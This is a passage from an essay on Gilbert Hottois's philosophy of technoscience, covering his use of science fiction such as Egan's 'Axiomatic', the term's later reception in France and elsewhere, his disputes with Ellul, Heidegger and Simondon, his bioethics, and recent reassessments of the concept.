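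Hottois doesn't claim much literary merit for *Prey*, but he values it as "almost a catalogue" of fears about nanotechnology, which a class could discuss one by one. He cites an analysis by John C. Bean of the University of Virginia as a model. Bean found it plausible that such machines could communicate and copy themselves, but implausible that they could see or steer. The main theoretical error was to expect things to work the same way at the atomic and everyday scales, when forces and materials behave very differently at each. Hottois concludes that readers learn less from the novel than from this kind of work on it. This is a sensible limit on what the novel can teach, and it means that the book may simply frighten anyone who reads it without a teacher.

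Robert Forward, a physicist with several patents, wrote in Gernsback's spirit. The starship in *The Flight of the Dragonfly* (1984) carries a robot called the Christmas Bush. It has six jointed arms, each ending in a similar structure a third of the size, and the branching continues down to hairs a few thousandths of a millimetre long. Parts of it detach to clean the ship or watch over the crew's health. Hottois recommends this friendly picture as an "antidote" because he thinks fear now dominates science fiction.

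Renard's speculative line leads to Egan's short story "Axiomatic" (1990). A bank robber shot and killed Mark Carver's wife, Amy, and years later the killer leaves prison. Carver still hates him and wants revenge, but he also opposes the death penalty because he believes that human life is sacred. He cannot give up either the hatred or the belief. In his world, shops sell implants the size of a grain of sand. The buyer inhales one, and it travels to the brain, where it releases tiny machines that rewire the connections between nerve cells to install a chosen conviction, temporarily or permanently. Customers can buy secular humanism but not hesitant agnosticism, because there is "no market for doubt".

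Carver orders an implant that will make him believe for three days that human life has no value. He hesitates to use it and wonders whether he will need another implant to persuade him to inhale the first. Then he goes to the killer, who tries to explain himself. Carver kills him, more or less by accident according to Hottois's summary. After the three days his doubts return, and he decides to buy a permanent version for the sake of "the freedom that certainty gives".

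The story complicates the usual idea that a person acts freely when he acts on his own convictions. Carver kills out of a conviction he chose himself, but he chose it because his existing convictions forbade the killing. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not later act against his present judgment. Carver does the opposite, making himself able to do later what he now thinks wrong. Anyone who holds him responsible for the killing will probably point to the first purchase, because he made that decision with his old values intact. The second purchase is harder to judge, because by then he has felt certainty and wants that feeling as much as the belief.

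Hottois noted in the margin, with two exclamation marks, the claim that the implant leaves free will unharmed and even lets people assert it. He follows the problem into Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992), where implants of this kind, called "mods", are common. They replace the sensation of hunger with a plain statement of what the body lacks. The hero has one that simulates his dead wife, so that he never has to mourn her, and an organisation installs another to make him loyal to it. People have always tried to govern their feelings through discipline, self-knowledge or the stories they tell themselves, which are symbolic methods in Hottois's sense. A mod governs feelings physically, and far more reliably. But once people can choose what they want, they have to ask what they want to want, and they can repeat the question indefinitely. Hottois asks who the subject of such a freedom could be.

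Hottois himself does not think that acting on the brain so precisely must abolish freedom, consciousness or personal identity, and he adds "on the contrary, perhaps". In Egan's world experiment can settle these questions, an assumption that Hottois recognises many philosophers and theologians would reject. They have a good case here. An experiment could show whether an implant changes what Carver believes and does, but it is hard to see how one could show whether he was responsible, because two observers might agree on every fact about his brain and still disagree about his responsibility.

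### Five ways of relating fiction to the future

The *Généalogies* distinguishes five conceptions of how science fiction relates to the future. It may anticipate the future, make people aware that there is one, keep an independent watch on it, educate people for change, or open their minds to possibilities. Hottois's lecture supplies examples for most of them. Forward's anticipation was active, since he hoped to help bring a technology about by predicting it. The classroom use of *Prey* is an example of education. The conception of science fiction as opening minds to possibilities corresponds to the assumption that all limits are contingent, and to the "new imaginary" of the thesis.

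Comparing science fiction with professional foresight, the work of institutes that draw up scenarios for governments, helps explain the idea of an independent watch. IWEPS's *La prospective est-elle de la science-fiction* explains that foresight, unlike science fiction, is meant to help people make decisions, so its scenarios have to be relevant and plausible. Because novelists don't work for decision-makers, they are free to examine what an official body would dismiss as far-fetched or find embarrassing, and nobody has to answer for the result.

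Some of the five conceptions are easier to test than others. We can compare an anticipation with what happened, and a teacher could find out whether pupils who study *Prey* understand nanotechnology better. But no event could refute a book meant only to open possibilities, as in the fifth conception. Hottois's case is hardest to refute there because he claims the least, but the fifth conception is little help to a reader who wants to know whether science fiction tells us anything true about the future.

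The view that science fiction is a criticism of the present is opposed to all five. On this view, a story set in the year 2300 is about the society in which its author lives. Hottois finds debatable what this view presupposes about a particular vision of technoscience and the way contemporary society receives it, and he wants to put the view into historical perspective. He points to the "prophetic" science fiction of the early period as a reminder that the genre once had other ambitions. Gernsback plainly expected readers to build what they read about.

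Some novels fit the view Hottois questions, that science fiction only criticises the present. *The Space Merchants* satirises the advertising industry of 1953, and few readers would take it as a forecast about Venus. Hottois himself says that science fiction is good material for studying how people perceived science at a given time, and that it can express what is politically or morally unacceptable in its day under the cover of entertainment. So he can hardly deny that it criticises the present, but his argument requires only that it also does more. "Axiomatic" supports him, because although the joke about the market for doubt is aimed at our own consumer society, the problem of responsibility arises from a technique that did not exist when Egan wrote.

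### Fiction as warning and as permission

Philosophers who use science fiction tend to know very little of it. Hottois says their reading is usually limited to *Frankenstein*, *Brave New World* and *1984*. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of responsibility, at least gave a reason for his choice. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which we discover what we value by imagining its loss. In 1979 he wrote that the serious side of science fiction lies in well-informed thought experiments that make such a loss vivid, and he cited Aldous Huxley. The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama went further, saying his book *Our Posthuman Future* would argue that "Huxley was right".

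A dispute in France shows how a single novel can dominate a debate. Around January 2010, opponents of nanotechnology repeatedly prevented official public meetings on the subject in Orsay, Lyon and Grenoble, and their chief reference was *1984*. Isabelle Jarry, a novelist on the commission who knew Orwell's work well, replied that they had misread him. She said that Orwell did not think technologies were totalitarian in themselves, and that he denounced the use of language and politics to alienate minds.

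The American bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt drew the opposite lesson from Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which follows a long succession of human species into the remote future. He thought it could teach that, in general secular terms, nothing about human nature is sacrosanct and people are therefore free to reshape it as they wish, provided that they act prudently, benevolently and with consenting collaborators. Hottois clearly prefers this view to Jonas's, and praises Stapledon's imagination as far wider than Huxley's.

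Engelhardt draws his lesson partly from Stapledon's novel and partly from secular principles he already held. Stapledon can show that we are able to imagine other human natures, and perhaps that our attachment to the present one is parochial. But whether anyone may produce such natures is a moral question, and Engelhardt answers it from his principles. Similarly, Jonas treats a frightening story as a warning because he had already decided that what it threatens is worth keeping. Hottois recommends reading more widely, so that we don't rely on a single novel. This helps against ignorance, but a reader of many novels still needs some way of telling which ones should influence a decision.

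The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared a "liberal" eugenics in which parents choose their children's genes, and Huxley's state-run hatcheries were no guide to that. His more basic objection was that science fiction in general encourages speculation that blurs the boundaries between human, animal and machine, and between the natural and the artificial. Hottois agrees that it does and thinks this is central to the genre, but he replies that research already crosses these boundaries. Nanotechnology works on atoms and molecules, where it makes no difference whether the material is alive, and digital technology turns all sights and sounds into the same manipulable code.

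The reply is convincing about where the blurring comes from, because researchers didn't need confused ideas from novels to make the Onco mouse. But it doesn't answer Habermas's moral concern. Even if technicians can cross a boundary, people may still need it to say who has rights, or which parts of a child's life the parents should leave alone.

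## What became of the concept, and Hottois's late restatement

Hottois introduced the word "technoscience" to make philosophers look at what researchers do. In the 1980s other writers adopted it for their own purposes, and in France it became mainly a term of blame. In *Forum de la Responsabilité Scientifique*, an interview with a French movement for scientific responsibility, Hottois (2006) said that the word had caused many misunderstandings. In his view, it only named the "intrinsic" link between contemporary science and technology. He thought most people accept this link, but philosophers find its consequences hard to accept.

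### From Lyotard to a term of blame

Hottois's encyclopedia entry *Technoscience* names Jean-François Lyotard, the theorist of the postmodern, as one of two French philosophers who spread the term in France and North America. Lyotard held that technoscience carries out Descartes's project of making human beings masters and possessors of nature. He thought the project had become technocratic and denounced its political ties with capitalism. In *La technoscience*, a lecture on hostility to technology and enthusiasm for it, Hottois quotes a 1988 passage in which Lyotard adds that the project also destabilises itself, because the "nature" to be mastered includes the human nervous system, genetic code and language. Hottois had noticed the same thing in the 1970s, but Lyotard tends to treat it as a reason for alarm.

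Bruno Latour used the plural, "technosciences", in *Science in Action* (1987) for everything that goes into making a scientific result, including researchers, institutions, machines and animals. On his view, a result spreads across the world because its supporters have built a strong network, not because everyone gradually recognises it as true. Hottois remarks that Latour brought society, more than technology, into the idea of science. Guchet adds that Latour was proposing a new way of looking at any science, old or new.

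In the 2006 interview, Hottois complained that sociologists who take this approach tend to erase the differences between scientific practices and others, such as art and politics. His example of a mood-altering drug helps explain the complaint. Latour's approach can explain why a company developed the drug and why doctors prescribe it, but the drug also has to work. Latour could reply that he counts the drug itself as a member of the network, but then some of the explanation lies in the drug's physical action, which Hottois wanted philosophers to study.

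The American theorist Donna Haraway gave the word its broadest meaning. Hottois says she made it a symbol for the whole tangle of sciences, technologies and societies, from purely symbolic practices to physical processes. The title of her 1997 book includes the OncoMouse, which is also Hottois's favourite example. *Toward a Philosophy of Technosciences* cites a count by Dominique Raynaud, made with Google's N-gram tool, in which almost 42 per cent of citations using the word refer to this book. The method is crude, but if the figure is roughly right, many readers met "technoscience" in a much wider sense than Hottois intended.

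Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018), in *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, write that Hottois lost control of the concept and that it lost content as people applied it to more things. Philosophers more or less reduced it to Bachelard's idea that scientists produce phenomena with their instruments, which was the idea Hottois had started from and wanted to go beyond.

In France, critics blamed technoscience for pollution, neoliberalism, globalisation, the disappearance of human values and much else, and linked all of it to American imperialism. Hottois objected that they saw only domination and control, and missed exploration and creativity. He found usage in the rest of continental Europe and in Latin America closer to his own. In a heading in the *Généalogies*, he calls the concept's evolution "doubly 'ironic'" and sets human beside abhuman technoscience, but the heading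 does not identify the two ironies.

### Ellul and Heidegger

In his lecture, Hottois presents Jacques Ellul as the model technophobe. Ellul argued in 1954 that technique is autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own momentum, drives politics and the economy, and is not influenced by morality. He believed that whatever is technically possible will be done. In his view, technique leaves nothing to choose because it always offers the most efficient solution, so he thought the phrase "technical culture" was nonsense. He saw a return to a civilisation of symbol and word, specifically Christian culture, as the only way out.

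Hottois says that Ellul exaggerated this autonomy to the point of caricature, yet Hottois had made much the same claim in *Le signe et la technique*. The lecture discusses at length the opposite view, which he associates with the Frankfurt School and Habermas. On this view, technical development is always something that people want and plan, and talk of inevitability suits the minority who profit from it.

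Heidegger's hostility rests on a longer history, which, as Hottois presents it, begins with Greek *technē*, a skill that helped nature bring forth what it could not bring forth alone. Over 2,500 years people came to treat nature as a stock of energy and materials, and then to treat themselves the same way. Heidegger called the resulting system *Gestell*, often translated as "enframing". Human beings are part of what this system puts to use, even though it looks like a tool in their hands. They cannot simply decide to leave it, and can at most prepare for a change by learning again to listen to language.

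Hottois objects most of all that Ellul and Heidegger both give language final authority. Both allow human beings to be saved through symbols but never by physically changing their condition. But neither ignored technology, so they are poor examples of the "foreclosure" Hottois had accused philosophers of in his thesis.

Hottois wanted a favourable view of technology that did not go to the other extreme and expect a technical solution to every problem. The lecture opens with a warning from Pierre Ducassé, a historian of technology, that this expectation, typical of the ordinary technophile, leaves philosophy with nothing to do. According to the *Généalogies*, bioethics and the work of Gilbert Simondon enriched Hottois's concept after the 1970s, and the lecture explains what each could offer.

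### Simondon's technical culture

Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of machines, blamed technophobia on an outdated culture. Schools still educated the elite mainly through literature and left them thinking of technique as a giant toolbox, when it had become a network surrounding everyone. Specialists therefore multiplied techniques that no common culture regulated, while other people withdrew into a culture no longer connected to the world they lived in. Simondon proposed education on the scale of the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*. He thought the new culture could be universal, because physical laws do not depend on what any community believes. He described Thales and the other early Greek philosophers as technicians who had freed themselves from their community through "a direct dialogue with the world".

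Hottois faults Simondon for exempting human beings from technical transformation. Simondon accepts that techniques may transform our surroundings, but holds that only culture may change us and that culture "must remain above all technique". Hottois points out that Simondon wrote before biotechnology and modern biomedicine could act on the brain and the genome. In 1999 the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk questioned whether humanism could rely on symbols alone, and Habermas denounced the idea of a technology for making human beings. Hottois places Simondon closer to Habermas than to Sloterdijk.

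He also criticises Simondon for identifying culture with language without recognising that language is itself artificial, with a subtle material and technical nature. This differs considerably from the thesis and *Le signe et la technique*, where technique was the opposite of language. The change gives Hottois a better answer to Robert's objection about language, but it weakens his old argument that technique differs in kind from anything symbolic. In the lecture he often writes "techno-symbolic", as if technique and the symbolic now belonged together.

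### Bioethics and Engelhardt's communities

Hottois came to bioethics partly by chance. Missa recounts that Wivina Demeester, the Belgian secretary of state for public health, was planning a national bioethics conference for 1987 and needed a secular speaker, because only the Catholic universities had worked on the subject in depth. Hottois sat on Belgium's national bioethics committee from 1996 to 2010. In 1984 he had doubted whether ethics could judge the remaking of human beings, but a committee has to give an opinion anyway. He came to prefer pragmatic consensus, which meant negotiating changes so that they caused as little suffering and opened as many possibilities as they could.

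In the interview, Hottois attributes the rise of bioethics mainly to two causes. Biomedical research intervenes in bodies and creates new things, and it does so in societies whose members no longer share one dominant morality. Tristram Engelhardt built a philosophy on the second cause. He distinguished persons, who reflect and choose, from the human bodies they happen to have. In his view, persons who share values may form communities and alter the bodies of consenting members. He saw no reason why only one species should descend from ours, and thought there might be as many as there are opportunities to reshape human nature.

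Hottois calls this position "evolutionist technophilia". It replaces the modern belief in one universal course of research with the idea of many courses, each following a community's own values. This makes sense for what a community chooses to research, but not for the results. One community may refuse to experiment on embryos, but if another finds a treatment that way, the treatment will work in both. Hottois appears to accept this distinction, since he says in the interview that the scope of scientific knowledge is not limited in advance to any group.

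Consent is a harder problem. Gnahy's *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience* mentions the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of genetically modified babies in November 2018. The children could not consent, whatever their parents agreed to, and each of Engelhardt's future species would begin with someone who had been modified without being able to consent. Lyotard's remark raises a further difficulty for Engelhardt, whose ethics depends on the autonomous person. If the brain that chooses is also material for research, then, as Hottois admits, that person survives only as a fiction inherited from the modern age.

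Hottois does not settle this in the lecture, but he sets conditions for the postmodern future. It must first realize the main modern ideals. It should preserve the diversity of living forms, cultures and techniques that we inherit, and reduce the suffering of all living things. It must not become a chaos in which the strongest destroy everyone else. These conditions separate him from simple enthusiasts, but they are universal demands, and a community that rejected them could ask why it should be bound by them.

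Gnahy describes Hottois's approach as "accompaniment", a term from end-of-life care, where a carer supports patients at their own pace without imposing a path. He contrasts this with the approach of Hans Jonas, who laid down a fixed imperative to preserve authentically human life. The comparison with care conveys Hottois's dislike of ready-made rules, but a carer follows the patient's wishes, and research has no wishes apart from those of the people involved. Missa describes a firmer approach, saying that Hottois also hoped to slow or channel the "blind and amoral" growth of technoscience.

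By the end of his life Hottois had become a cautious technophile. He told his interviewer that we should not declare any limit impassable in advance, which does not mean that everything is possible. In a 2018 book that Missa quotes, he called the ethically aware technical transformation of human beings the "best bet" for the species in the long term.

### The restatement of 2018

The chapter *Technoscience*, which appeared in English in 2018, expands an essay that Hottois published in 2006 in a collection edited by Goffi. It surveys the uses of the word and claims that a plural subject conducts technoscientific research and development and needs a moral conscience. It also claims that anyone studying technoscientific objects needs a "methodological and operational materialism".

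The interview, from the same year as the original essay, helps to explain why the subject is plural. Hottois says that a researcher is often best placed to foresee a dangerous use and then has a duty to warn others. But the eventual uses depend on many people outside science. Holding the researcher morally responsible for every use would lead to paralysis, because any knowledge can serve good or bad ends. Responsibility therefore has to be shared with those who pay for research, sell its products and use them. A conscience for such a group would presumably be something like the committees on which Hottois sat. The obvious danger of sharing responsibility this widely is that no particular person has to answer for the outcome.

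Hottois did not want this conscience to dictate what researchers study. In 1945 Vannevar Bush called science "the endless frontier". In response, a European Union report of 1997–98 described society as the ultimate frontier and called for research to solve the problems of society and business and to deliver results. Hottois thought this went much too far. He compared it to *Brave New World*, in which the Administrator, a scientist, has given up free curiosity for the sake of social order. He preferred the approach of Christian de Duve, a Nobel laureate in medicine, who wanted researchers to work without prescribed goals while staying alert to useful applications and risks.

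Hottois, the inventor of "technoscience", defends free curiosity as the freedom to start work without promising a result. He can do so even though his concept does away with the line between pure and applied research, because people can build things, as well as theorise, without promising a result.

Operational materialism is the working assumption that the objects of technoscience are material and that people can act on them. Calling it "methodological" limits the claim to how we should study these objects. A researcher who wants to change a patient's memory must assume that memory has a physical basis, whatever she believes about the soul. In the interview, Hottois speaks of a "materialisation" of science, which the old Western idealism about knowledge resists.

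The two claims fit together because the people who conduct and judge research are also among its objects and can be changed by it. They can use a materialist method to learn what they are able to alter, but not whether they should, so they also need a conscience. However, the same techniques can alter conscience too, as in Egan's "Axiomatic", where convictions are for sale. If materialism is only a method, it does not follow that a moral conviction is nothing but a state of the brain. This still leaves open how far to trust a conviction that somebody has installed.

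The *Généalogies* ends with a six-page epilogue, "Des images aux concepts" ("From images to concepts"). In his Montpellier lecture, Hottois uses Heidegger to illustrate how images can lie behind concepts. Heidegger thought about technique through a hammer in *Being and Time*, later through a hydroelectric plant, and finally through cybernetics. Unlike the plant, a hammer suggests a tool that someone picks up and puts down. The novels show communities that disagree about what to become, and bodies and minds that people can rework. The claims of 2018 can be read as expressing these images in concepts.

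### Is technoscience a useful concept?

The French philosopher François-David Sebbah asked in the title of a 2010 book whether technoscience was an epistemological thesis or "the devil's daughter". As Guchet reports, Sebbah found that the word conveys feelings and value judgments before it offers any theory of scientific practice. Journalists and activists now use the word, but scientists do not. Guchet and Sebbah nevertheless both think the idea can be saved.

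Guchet wants to join two senses of "technoscience". In the epistemological sense, researchers use technical means to produce the reality they study. In the political sense, governments and firms organise research like a business, with benchmarking and methods borrowed from the car industry. He complains that public debates on nanotechnology dwell on citizens' hopes and values and neglect the objects in the laboratory. He would start from the objects, and his example is a March 2010 report by a French health agency on products containing nanomaterials, including antibacterial socks, self-cleaning cement and sun lotion.

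The report describes a test on two almost identical products, only one of which contained carbon nanotubes. The testers sanded and drilled both and found no difference between them, and most of the nanoparticles released came from the varnish. So we cannot judge the risk from a list of ingredients. We have to know how people make, use, wear out and throw away a product, which is both a technical and a political question. Guchet takes from Simondon the idea that a technical object is defined by its relations with its surroundings, and proposes that technoscience is a science of individual things rather than classes.

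The example is excellent, but the definition goes further than it needs to. A health agency that wants to regulate nanoparticles must still sort them into kinds, by size, shape or surface, or it would have to test every product individually.

*Toward a Philosophy of Technosciences* also proposes to build the concept of technoscience on the character of its objects, in reply to critics who dismiss the term as a buzzword. Bensaude Vincent and Loeve would then examine what we can know about these objects, what kind of being they have, and which political and ethical questions they raise. Loeve and colleagues give plastics as an example, because they keep affecting the world long after people stop using them. Starting from objects gives the term something definite to refer to, but it is less clear that objects alone can set technoscience apart, since a physicist might study a carbon nanotube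 simply to test a theory.

In *Elusive memories of technoscience* (2005), the British sociologist of science Barry Barnes argues that if science and technology have merged, they must once have been separate, but that separate institutions and occupations for them are a product of modern society. We should therefore expect to find technoscience everywhere in earlier periods with less division of labour, yet we seem to remember very little of it. Barnes suggests that this may be because we classify past practices by their function, and pick out different functions at different times. An apothecary who learned about plants by making remedies could count as a craftsman or a technoscientist, depending on what the historian is looking for.

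Jullien (2010), in *Technosciences, un nouveau régime ?*, makes a related complaint about a book by Bensaude Vincent that presents technoscience as a change of regime that forces us to reassess all the old distinctions. Jullien thinks that judging the history of science this way means giving in rather quickly to the "mirages of postmodernism".

Nordmann (2010), in *Science in the Context of Technology*, suggests a way to avoid the historical problem. He treats "science" and "technoscience" as ideas by which researchers interpret their work, so the same laboratory practice may count as either. Researchers who see their work as science try to separate what nature contributes to an experiment from what they contribute. Those who see it as technoscience consider this impossible or unnecessary, an attitude he calls "ontological indifference", borrowing the term from the historian Peter Galison.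 For example, someone testing a drug on an Onco mouse wants to know whether the tumour shrinks, and need not ask how much of it is natural.

Nordmann also rejects the French use of "technoscience" as a term of blame, because for him it is neither commercial science nor science deformed by outside interests. He thinks science and technoscience have always existed side by side, and gives cosmology as an example of the first and pharmacy of the second. What may have changed is whether research is guided by the ideal of seeking truth or that of solving current problems. Only people attached to the older ideal of seeking truth will notice a break, and he grants that they may be right to feel a loss, since that ideal also encouraged public criticism.

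This largely answers Barnes, because Nordmann does not need a past in which science and technology were really separate. It also fits Hottois's original complaint, since philosophers who ignored the technical side of research would have been wrong in any century. It fits less well with his story that an operative science displaced an ancient one that only looked and defined, and Barnes's apothecary belongs to neither stage of that story.
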